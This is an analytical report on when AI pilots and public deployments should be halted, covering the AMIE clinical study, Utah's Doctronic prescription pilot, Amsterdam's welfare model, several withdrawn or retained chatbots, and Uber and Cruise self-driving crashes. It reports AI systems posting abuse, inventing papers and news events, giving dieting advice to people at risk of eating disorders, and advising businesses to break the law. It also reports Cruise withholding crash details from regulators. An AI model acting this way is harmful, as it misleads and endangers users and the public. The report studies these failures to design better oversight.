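The rule of three puts the limit for 100 clean conversations at about 3%, but that figure is too low here because the conversations were split between two models. AMIE had become slow after 50 conversations, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, and they describe no second pause to check. Gemini 2.5 Flash had only about 50 clean conversations, so its limit is nearly 6%.

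The count also depends on what qualifies as a stop. The physician spoke up three times in ways that didn't count as one. The physician once asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency (there wasn't one), once explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and once corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. A plan that counted near misses might have included some of these, and three events in 100 conversations are compatible with a true rate of almost 8%.

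The researchers also limited the study to adults who were already registered at the clinic and its online portal and had English as their recorded primary language, a single complaint, and a device other than a mobile phone. Triage staff had already removed anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies because of the ethics committee's constraints, and patients with mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for those complaints.

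Two people with excluded conditions got through the screening because they had booked their visits for one reason but wanted to discuss another, which came out during the chat. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The researchers left both people out of the 100.

These exclusions were sensible for a first study, but they kept out many of the patients most likely to meet the first stopping criterion. A clinic that later opened AMIE to people with depression would have to restart its count.

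Because a physician was ready to correct every error, the study tested AMIE and the physician together. In such a pilot, harm to patients is a poor measure of the software because the physician is there to prevent it. It is more useful to record how often the physician had to correct something and how serious each error was.

### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

The company Doctronic has an AI system that renews prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The waiver came from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024 to let companies test AI under temporarily relaxed rules.

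A patient proves their identity, photographs the label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 despite its title. It runs for 12 months. Renewals began that December, The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported. Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the contract, divides the pilot into three phases:

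| Phase | Review by physicians | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1: first 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| 2: next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3: everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

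This is more detail about exposure and review than many pilots offer. The contract calls the measures "benchmarks" but gives no number for any of them, so agreement with physicians in 60% of cases would satisfy it as well as 99%.

The phases also advance by number of patients. As the contract is written, the 251st patient's prescription goes to the pharmacy before any physician has checked it, regardless of the results for the first 250. That number is in doubt because the contract refers to 250 patients, while Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The contract's list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and women's health. If those are the classes meant, physicians would check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

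In the third phase, physicians could easily miss a rare fault because they review only a sample. Suppose the service handles 1,000 renewals a month and two of them are dangerous. Physicians who review 5% of the renewals have about a one in ten chance of seeing at least one of the two, and reviewing 10% raises that chance to about one in five.

### What happens after a failure

The contract sets clear triggers for handing a single request over to a human. If pharmacy records show a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Any pharmacist can send a renewal back, and any patient can ask for human review. These safeguards work only when someone notices the problem or the system has the information it needs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a medical journal article in which researchers wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the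 system does not see." They had found no public evidence that Doctronic's system had access to patients' laboratory results or their physicians' notes.

If Doctronic breaks one of its obligations, the Office may first ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the company can't produce a plan that the Office considers adequate, the contract becomes void and the state's licensing division may enforce the usual rules again. The contract sets no deadline for these steps and doesn't suspend the service while they take place.

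The Office and Doctronic may also each terminate the contract at any time, for any reason. By Elster's test, this clause commits neither of them, because the Office needs no evidence to stop but would still be free to continue after 20 harmful renewals.

Termination is also too drastic a response to a moderate concern, which calls for a pause. The Office could probably impose one, because it can require extra safeguards and approve written changes to the proposal. But the contract doesn't describe a pause, so it sets no conditions for restarting.

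Doctronic must send monthly reports and tell the Office about any complaint or adverse health outcome it learns of, but the contract doesn't specify how quickly the company must report a serious one. The company may request a single extension of up to 12 months, and the Office must decide before the first term ends. The final report, which must cover any harm to users, is due up to 30 days after the term ends, so the Office may have to decide on the extension before it receives that report.

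### The dispute of April 2026

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update on its web page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot was still in its first phase, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and it rated none of those it reported above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the Office thought these weaknesses were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

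Utah's medical licensing board was not reassured. The contract included a promise to share the benchmark results with the board, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote on 20 April that its members had learned of the pilot only once the system was live. The board also misdated the agreement to January 2026, when the parties had signed it more than two months earlier.

The board mainly argued that a physician who renews a prescription has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug is causing side effects or interacting badly with a new one, and whether it still works. Without that assessment, it said, patients who keep renewing can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion.

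The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the division and the Office acknowledged that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed. They said the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plans before launch and that the Office's director had explained the safeguards at the board's March meeting. They also said that the board's role was advisory and that it should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. They invited its members to examine the pilot's data with them.

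The state had the better argument on the immediate question. As long as a physician checks each renewal, a suspension prevents only the errors that the physician also misses, and it takes the service away from people who may have no regular doctor. But the physicians were Doctronic's own, so the check was less independent than the state implied in its letter.

The board was also worried about later phases, when the check would come afterwards or not at all, and here the state's case was weaker. The directors wrote that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase could begin, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The contract sets no number for any benchmark, so neither promise can be tested. If the state had proposed a threshold before launch, the board could have challenged it while the plan was still easy to change,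 though a threshold might not have satisfied members who thought every renewal needed a physician.

### Changes without a halt

Two weeks later, in a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded with its own proposed changes to concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised about particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, one of the drugs that the CAST investigators stopped giving in 1989, from the list of about 190 medicines. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some patients, but its safety depends on the condition of the patient's heart, which cannot be examined in a text interview.

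For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the Office wanted the system to ask about bleeding and recent surgery before each renewal and to pass any worrying answer to a physician. Patients on those drugs would also need a physician visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. The Office wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their health records, because a requirement might shut out people without a regular doctor.

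The memo is inconsistent about the original list of drugs. It defends the list partly by saying that it excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, but a few pages later it calls for laboratory results before the system renews several drugs on the list.

The episode offers some support for discretion. A rule based on the number of serious incidents would not have led to flecainide's removal, because the state's last update had recorded none. Physicians spotted the danger by reading the list. But they could have done that before launch, when the service had no patients for a removal to affect.

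### Company claims and reported results

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 of the 720 renewals recommended per 1,000 requests.

It is hard to judge whether 91% agreement is good without knowing how often two physicians reading the same request would disagree. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 9% is due to errors by the system. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. An overall rate counts a dispute about paperwork the same as one about a dangerous drug interaction. The physician and the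 system can also agree and both be wrong if the physician sees no more of the patient's record than the system does.

More figures came out in October 2026, when the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had given the state. Nonalgorithmic, a physician's website, summarises them alongside the company's public claims:

| Where the figure comes from | What it shows |
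|---|---|
| Doctronic's public statements | 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events |
| Doctronic's data for the state, January to September | 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600 |
| Physicians' reviews of renewals | 13 flagged for safety, with both reviewing physicians disagreeing with the AI |
| The state's own check | Still under way in November, with ten volunteer clinicians |

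So even the numbers in the state's files came from the company. The 97% can't be compared directly with the earlier 91%, which covered only cases from the first five months in which the system recommended renewal.

The 13 safety flags are the closest thing here to an incident count, but their meaning depends on how many renewals the physicians reviewed. Suppose Utah had decided before launch to tolerate one flag per 200 renewals. The state should then have expected no more than three flags if they came from fewer than 600 completed renewals, or 11 or 12 if they came from all 2,317 requests. Thirteen would be far over the limit in the first case and unremarkable in the second. A written rule would have specified in advance which total to use.

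Utah expanded its programme while this review was going on. In October it launched more health pilots, in areas including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three companies besides Doctronic, and two large health systems that had signed on. The outside evaluators are better than relying mainly on a company's own physicians, provided that somebody has told them which results should end a pilot.

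### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Of the three pilots, only Amsterdam's ended because of its results. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation for possible errors or fraud. *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint account of it in 2025.

Before the live test, the developers chose to measure bias by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups, such as Dutch and non-Dutch nationals or men and women. An early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, so the developers adjusted the weight of cases in the training data until the gap shrank.

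In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for about three months. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official responsible for welfare, decided to end the project.

The city could recognise the failure because it kept using the same measure after launch. The model would have looked fair if the city had relied on the earlier tests. The pilot's fixed length also helped, because continuing past three months required a decision, whereas an open-ended pilot continues unless someone intervenes. But people whom the model wrongly flags in the first week get no benefit from a decision made months later.

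### Which parts are missing

The AMIE study and the Doctronic contract leave similar gaps when set against the seven parts of a rule:

| Part | AMIE study | Doctronic contract |
|---|---|---|
| Event or measure | Four criteria for interrupting a chat | Agreement with physicians, requests for a physician, complaints, adverse outcomes |
| Exposure | 100 completed chats, all watched | 250 patients, then 1,000, then a monthly sample |
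| Threshold for halting the pilot | None published | None |
| How often someone checks | Continuously, with a full review after ten patients | Monthly reports |
| Action | Interrupt the chat | Request a plan, void the contract or terminate it |
| Decision holder | The watching physician, for one chat only | The Office, or the company |
| Restart condition | Staff review after the planned pause, with no published standard | None |

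Both teams specified what they would monitor and how many people they would include, but neither published a numerical threshold for halting the pilot. Three pilots are too few to show how common this gap is, but the Australian model scenario described earlier also lacks such a threshold.

One legitimate reason for leaving the number out is that, before launch, Utah had no reliable figure for how often one physician would overrule another's renewal on safety grounds, so any threshold might have seemed arbitrary. The state could have used the first phase to measure this by having two physicians review each request separately, without seeing the AI's answer. It could then have used their rate of disagreement to set the threshold before comparing either of them with the system.

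The rule could be short. Suppose the state would accept physicians overruling one renewal in 200 on safety grounds, but not one in 50. It could write that if physicians overrule four or more of the first 250 renewals on safety grounds, they will keep checking every renewal in advance until the company has found and fixed the cause. A service at the acceptable rate would fail this test about 4% of the time, and one at the unacceptable rate about 74%, so roughly a quarter of bad services would still pass. If the state instead set the limit at six or more overrulings in 500 renewals, it would catch about 93% of bad services, with about the same risk of delaying a good one.

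The contract also has no provision for patients if the service stops, such as someone waiting for blood pressure tablets on the day the Office terminates it. Utah's existing rules partly fill this gap. According to the Office's May memo, they let a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine the patient is already taking, without the prescriber's approval. The refill can cover 30 days or the amount last dispensed. The contract could have required Doctronic to direct patients to that option and give them the record they would need.

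Neither document has a rule for what to do when the system changes. The AMIE team replaced the model halfway through and continued the same count. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and "feedback loops" that use patients' outcomes in training, but it doesn't commit to returning the service to an earlier phase after an update. A new version could therefore renew prescriptions based on an older version's record, without physicians first checking any of its renewals. To prevent this, the contract could require physicians to check a new batch of renewals before they are issued, after any change that could affect a decision.

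## What led operators to withdraw public chatbots, or to keep them running?

The AMIE and Utah teams at least published what they would watch for. The operators of the six public AI systems below seem to have published no stopping rule before launch, so the only evidence of how they decided is what they did after people complained.

| System | First known warning | Use by then | From warning to halt | Who halted it | What followed |
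|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Offensive posts within hours of launch, March 2016 | Over 96,000 posts by the halt | Under 16 hours | Microsoft | An apology |
| Galactica demo | Researchers' examples of false papers, November 2022 | Not published | Two days at most | Meta | Researchers could still get the model |
| Tessa | A complaint in October 2022 | About 2,500 people by the halt | Seven months | The charity that offered it | Apologies, and a dispute with the vendor |
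| MyCity chatbot | A press investigation in March 2024 | "Thousands of people" | 22 months | A new mayor | Permanent closure |
| Apple's news summaries | Complaints by mid-December 2024 | Not published | About five weeks | Apple | A return in 2025, with a warning label |
| America.gov | Publicity on launch day, September 2026 | Not published | No halt | Nobody | Some answers changed within a day |

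### Tay and Galactica

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that posted on Twitter in the style of a young American woman. Within hours of its launch on 23 March 2016, it began repeating users' racist remarks and then produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, according to *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted by the blogger Hasnain. By then it had posted more than 96,000 times, Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports. Microsoft apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

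A team launching a Twitter chatbot in 2016 could have written a single-event trigger for a racially abusive post. It would have been harder to notice such a post among the roughly 100 that Tay produced each minute. Suppose that 1% of Tay's posts were abusive. By the rule of three, a reviewer who read a random 300 would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Tay produced 300 posts in three minutes, and reading them at five seconds each would take 25 minutes. The trigger would therefore have fired within about half an hour of the abuse reaching that level, and withdrawing Tay an hour sooner would have prevented about 6,000 posts.

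Microsoft blamed Tay's posts on a coordinated effort by some users. That may explain the posts but doesn't excuse them, because a bot that talks to strangers on a public network will meet hostile ones. It does show a weakness in rules that stop a system after a single event, since anyone who can provoke the event can shut the system down. For Tay, a shutdown would have been right anyway, because bystanders saw the posts. But if a user spends an hour tricking a private chatbot into insulting him, nobody else is hurt, and a halt would take the service away from everyone. The definition of an incident should therefore depend on who could be harmed, not on whether the user meant well.

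On 15 November 2022, Meta launched a demonstration of Galactica, a model it had trained on 48 million scientific articles. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, announced that Galactica would turn a line of text into a paper with relevant references. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, showed that it wrote convincing papers with no research behind them. Vice reported that some cited real scientists for work that did not exist. Another researcher, Willie Agnew, found that Galactica returned nothing for "racism" or "AIDS".

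Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. In its announcement, reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), Meta thanked people for their feedback and said that the demo was paused "for now", without naming a fault or a condition for restarting it. The model's code stayed available for anyone to use, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, so the halt mainly protected people who would have used the website.

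Pre-launch testing of Galactica would have triggered a stopping rule for invented references. If one paper in five contained an invented reference, a tester who generated 20 papers and checked every reference would have a 99% chance of finding one. When testers can find a fault in an afternoon, the threshold for it should be part of the decision to launch.

After Meta withdrew Galactica, LeCun complained that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it". He had some reason to be annoyed. The critics had shown that Galactica could mislead people, but not that it had harmed anyone, and researchers lost an easy way to study its faults. Whether Meta halted the demo unnecessarily depends on how many invented references it was prepared to accept, which it never said.

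### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers had built it with NEDA's funding to choose only from replies that people had written in advance. Cass, the company that ran Tessa for free, added a feature in 2022 that let the chatbot compose new answers. Cass's chief executive says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says nobody told the charity about it and that NEDA would have refused, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

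The first known warning came in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had urged her to swap "unhealthy" snacks such as chips for fruit. The wording soon disappeared. Cass says that NEDA reported another unsuitable answer from the new feature in early 2023, and that Cass corrected it. Thompson says she doesn't know which answer Cass means.

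In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. She described the exchange on social media and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later, on 30 May.

TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reported that NEDA partly blamed "bad actors" who had tricked the chatbot, Tessa. That explanation hardly fits Maxwell, whose opening question was one any visitor might ask. The psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice when she tried Tessa, according to Gizmodo. About 2,500 people had used the chatbot, and outsiders could not tell how many had received such advice.

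Thompson said that such advice was against NEDA's policy, so before launch the charity could have turned the policy into a rule that Tessa would go offline after one answer that recommended restricting food or losing weight. When the rule would have stopped Tessa depends on its wording. Ostroff thought the snack advice plainly promoted dieting, and if NEDA had agreed, the rule would have taken Tessa offline in October 2022, seven months sooner. A more lenient reader might have accepted it as ordinary advice about fruit. Tessa might then have been stopped by the answer that Cass says it corrected in early 2023, or only by Maxwell's screenshots, which would have saved no time.

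The condition for restarting Tessa might have mattered more than the trigger for taking it offline. Cass says the snack advice was part of Tessa's prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denies that her team wrote the advice. If NEDA had needed to find the source of the advice before putting Tessa back online, it would have found this disagreement in October and had reason to ask what else Cass had changed.

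A chatbot with prewritten replies is also unusually easy to check, because software can compare each reply with the approved list and block any that isn't on it. With this check, NEDA would have known from a single unlisted reply that someone had altered the system, whether or not Cass mentioned the upgrade, and before anyone had to judge whether the reply was harmful.

NEDA shut Tessa down two days before the chatbot was due to replace the charity's helpline staff on 1 June (Fortune, 2023). NEDA later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa had been separate decisions. People who wanted to talk to someone had neither the helpline nor the chatbot, although NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of other services.

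### MyCity

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules, as part of its MyCity website project. On 29 March 2024, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that it gave unlawful advice. It told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. A spokesperson for the city's technology office called it a "pilot beta product" that had already given accurate answers to thousands of people, according to Engadget (2024).

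New York City kept its AI chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams said the team would fix the problems, and the website gained a stronger warning not to treat the answers as legal advice. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (The Markup, 2024) reports that when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied that it could. The next day, the chatbot suggested that an employer may fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, according to *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024).

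Adams defended the decision by saying, "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." He was right that public use reveals faults that testers miss, but these faults were easy to find. A city employee could have discovered before launch, by asking, that the chatbot couldn't correctly state the minimum wage. Adams also needed to set a deadline for improvement, because without one no result could count against his argument.

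The city had already, in effect, stated a threshold. At a panel discussion that March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, said that government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time", as Air Canada had when its chatbot misstated a refund policy. Written as a rule, that would mean pausing the chatbot the first time it advised someone to break the law, and the city would have had to do so by 29 March 2024 at the latest. A pause would have done business owners little harm because they could still read the city web pages that the chatbot drew on.

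Instead, the city expanded the chatbot in March 2025 to cover general government services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) found that it still gave inconsistent answers to identical questions, and that officials had no plans to take it out of beta testing. People asked it more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. At that rate, it would have answered about 24,000 questions between the first press report and its closure.

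The auditors also disputed the technology office's claim that more than 95% of answers were accurate. The office had calculated accuracy as a share of the questions recorded with answers. When the auditors calculated it as a share of all questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. A rule to pause the chatbot when accuracy fell below 95% would have paused it that month under the auditors' calculation, but never under the office's. The two sides also disagreed about which total to use for users' ratings. Fifty of the 70 people who rated an answer disapproved of it, which is 71% of ratings but about 2% of all questions. Neither figure measures the error rate, because users don't complain about wrong answers they believe or rate them badly.

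Adams left office at the end of 2025. In January his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. The chatbot cost about half a million dollars, and Mamdani acknowledged that cutting it would not close the gap. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

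The chatbot's closure was permanent, but the city still had no better way to stop the next chatbot. A law passed in 2025 required the city to create an office to assess its algorithms and handle complaints about them. The office was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

### Apple's news summaries and America.gov

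In October 2024 Apple released a feature that used AI to summarize phone notifications, including news alerts. One summary of a BBC alert falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive, had shot himself. Another said that Israel's prime minister had been arrested, when the *New York Times* headline was about a warrant for his arrest. Willison (2024) had noted both errors by 14 December.

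The BBC complained to Apple that month and heard nothing until January, when Apple promised to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. After further criticism and another bad summary, of a *Washington Post* alert, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The suspension arrived in test versions of the next software update, so it took effect for people only once they installed a version that contained it. An operator whose AI runs on other people's devices needs a way to turn it off remotely, or it can't rely on halting within its stated time.

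A rule to suspend the feature after a single false report of a death or an arrest would have taken effect by mid-December, about a month before Apple suspended it. But Apple has so many users that even a very accurate version would keep triggering the rule. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders said that the feature should return only once there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, which is equally impractical because no test can show zero risk.

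Apple could have used old headlines to test a limit above zero without involving the public. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 1,000 invented a serious event, it would have needed about 3,000 summaries with no such invention. At ten seconds each, one person could have checked them in just over eight hours. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would have taken 300,000 summaries and about 100 working days.

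Apple never published a condition for restarting its AI summaries. They returned in a test version of its software on 22 July 2025, AppleInsider reported, and later in the public release. They now carried a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that users soon found odd summaries again. New York had also responded to wrong answers with a stronger warning. Such warnings leave readers to catch errors that the operator could not prevent, which is hard for people who read only the summary.

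The United States government launched America.gov, a chatbot for federal information and services, on 29 September 2026. On its first day it told users that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 presidential election, contradicting President Trump. Opposition politicians shared the answers widely. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it responded to the same question by stating that it did not comment on past elections. Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users still got answers while others got refusals. Nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had changed the settings, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the service.

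An accuracy trigger would not have fired on the election answers, because official records supported them, but it might have fired on health advice. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), a physician put 37 health questions to the chatbot and got both right and wrong answers. If officials had written a severity scale before launch, they could have graded the wrong answers on the second day.

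### Does publicity decide what operators withdraw?

All five withdrawals came after public criticism. Operators may have been responding to embarrassment, regardless of how serious the harm was. Alternatively, serious harm may have led to both the criticism and the withdrawals, in which case the criticism itself made little difference.

Tessa is the closest case to a controlled comparison, because the operator and the chatbot's purpose stayed the same. After Ostroff's complaint in October 2022, the offending words disappeared and Tessa stayed online. After Maxwell's public post in May 2023, NEDA withdrew it within a day. This suggests that publicity led to the withdrawal, but two other differences could also have contributed. The advice Maxwell reported, to cut up to 1,000 calories a day, was worse than the advice Ostroff reported, to choose fruit over chips, and by May the charity was already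 under scrutiny for closing its helpline.

The severity of the possible harm does not by itself explain the other cases well. Meta withdrew Galactica after two days over invented papers that might mislead readers, while New York kept a chatbot that told employers they could break labour law. A worker who lost her job because her employer believed the chatbot would have suffered far more than a reader who looked for a paper that didn't exist.

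Publicity is not enough to force a withdrawal. In New York, the chatbot's errors made national news within a week, yet the city kept it online for another 22 months. Nor is publicity always necessary. Amsterdam ended its Smart Check welfare model because of its own measurements, two years before journalists published their account of the project.

Decision makers also seem to be influenced by what they would lose from a halt. Meta could drop a website and keep its model. Adams would have had to withdraw part of a project he had promoted as a better way to run the city, whereas Mamdani could use the same decision to criticise his predecessor. Press reports still played a part, because a member of Mamdani's transition team had read them and suggested closing the chatbot to save money. The closure under a new mayor fits the experiments in which bringing in a new decision maker helped executives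 to abandon a failing product. It doesn't show that Mamdani judged the chatbot more fairly, because a successor from a rival political camp may be as eager to close a project as its founder is to keep it.

These cases cannot show how often publicity matters, because almost all of them are known through publicity. If a hospital quietly switches off a chatbot after a bad weekly review, no newspaper is likely to report it. Even if the five withdrawals were a random sample, the true share that follow public criticism could be as low as 55% (the lower 95% confidence bound). Estimating how often operators stop at all requires a much larger collection, such as the study of 1,213 AI incidents. New York's case does, however, disprove the claim that a public scandal will always stop a harmful chatbot.

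### Using a public complaint as a trigger

As far as the public record shows, outsiders noticed the problem first in most of these cases, so an operator would be foolish to ignore them. But publicity itself is a poor trigger for stopping, because the loudest complaints come from people with an audience, and a resident who loses a benefit payment may have none. True but awkward answers can also attract publicity. If officials did change America.gov because of the attention, they removed accurate answers.

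A public complaint could instead start a timed check. For the city with the housing benefit chatbot, the rule might require staff, within two hours of any report, to find the original conversation, grade the answer on the severity scale and apply the trigger for that grade. The same deadline would apply whether the report was an email from one resident or a front-page story. Under such a rule, staff would have examined Ostroff's screenshots in the same way as Maxwell's.

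Staff checking a complaint should read the stored conversation before asking the chatbot the question again. When The Markup repeated one user's question to the New York chatbot, it got two very different answers, neither like the original. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer one time in five, three attempts will all miss it about half the time, and ten will all miss it about one time in ten. Failing to reproduce the answer is therefore weak evidence that the complaint was wrong, but it gives a team that wants to keep the system running an easy reason to close the case.

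## What has halted self-driving trials on public roads?

Failures of self-driving cars are better documented than those of the chatbots in the previous section, whose failure rates outsiders could rarely find out. Since 2021, operators of self-driving cars have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. In California they also need a permit, which the state can restrict or withdraw. Uber, Cruise and Waymo have each halted driving on public roads after an incident, and all three later resumed at least some of it.

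### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. One employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber immediately stopped testing on public roads in every city, and eight days later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state.

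The single death in Uber's trial was strong evidence that its cars were less safe than ordinary drivers. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. If Uber's cars had driven about three million test miles by the time of the crash, a fleet as safe as ordinary drivers would have had only about a 3% chance of a fatal crash over that distance.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact but then held off braking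 for a second, a delay engineers had added to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. Uber had also switched off the carmaker's own emergency braking while its software was driving, so braking depended on the employee, who had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the safety operator's inattention as the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, and the company's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no manager responsible for assessing risks. In autumn 2017 it had removed the second employee from each car. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings.

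Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves in the previous 18 months, and in most of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. A limit on crashes caused by Uber's software would probably not have halted the tests in time. Checking the recordings of employees in the cars might have done so. If employees were using their phones on one shift in ten, a manager who watched 30 shifts would have had a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. A trial that relies on a person to catch the system's errors also needs a stopping rule that covers that person's lapses.

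Uber resumed testing nine months later, only in Pittsburgh and under tighter limits. Each car carried two employees and drove only on weekdays, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, with the carmaker's emergency braking switched on. Uber never resumed testing in Arizona, and it agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, days after a state commission allowed it to charge for rides at all hours, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV considered both options too drastic and agreed with Cruise on a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department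 of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cutting a fleet makes a fault occur less often each day but does not fix it.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. A robotaxi normally pulls over after a collision to reach a safe state, but the software had misclassified this one as a side impact. A deployer that designs a safe state for its system should test how the system gets there, including when someone is already hurt.

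Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. The department later said the video it saw ended at the car's first stop, and that it did not receive the full recording until 13 October. A law firm Cruise hired to review the episode found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not told the officials about the dragging, so on either account the DMV did not know the most important fact about the crash.

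The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both safety and misrepresentation. By then the fleet had kept running for 22 days with a fault that could have injured the next person trapped under a car. Cruise paused its driverless cars in other states two days later. California's new rules, in the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That minimum would not cover what a car does after the impact. The department can request more data, but only if it knows there is more to request.

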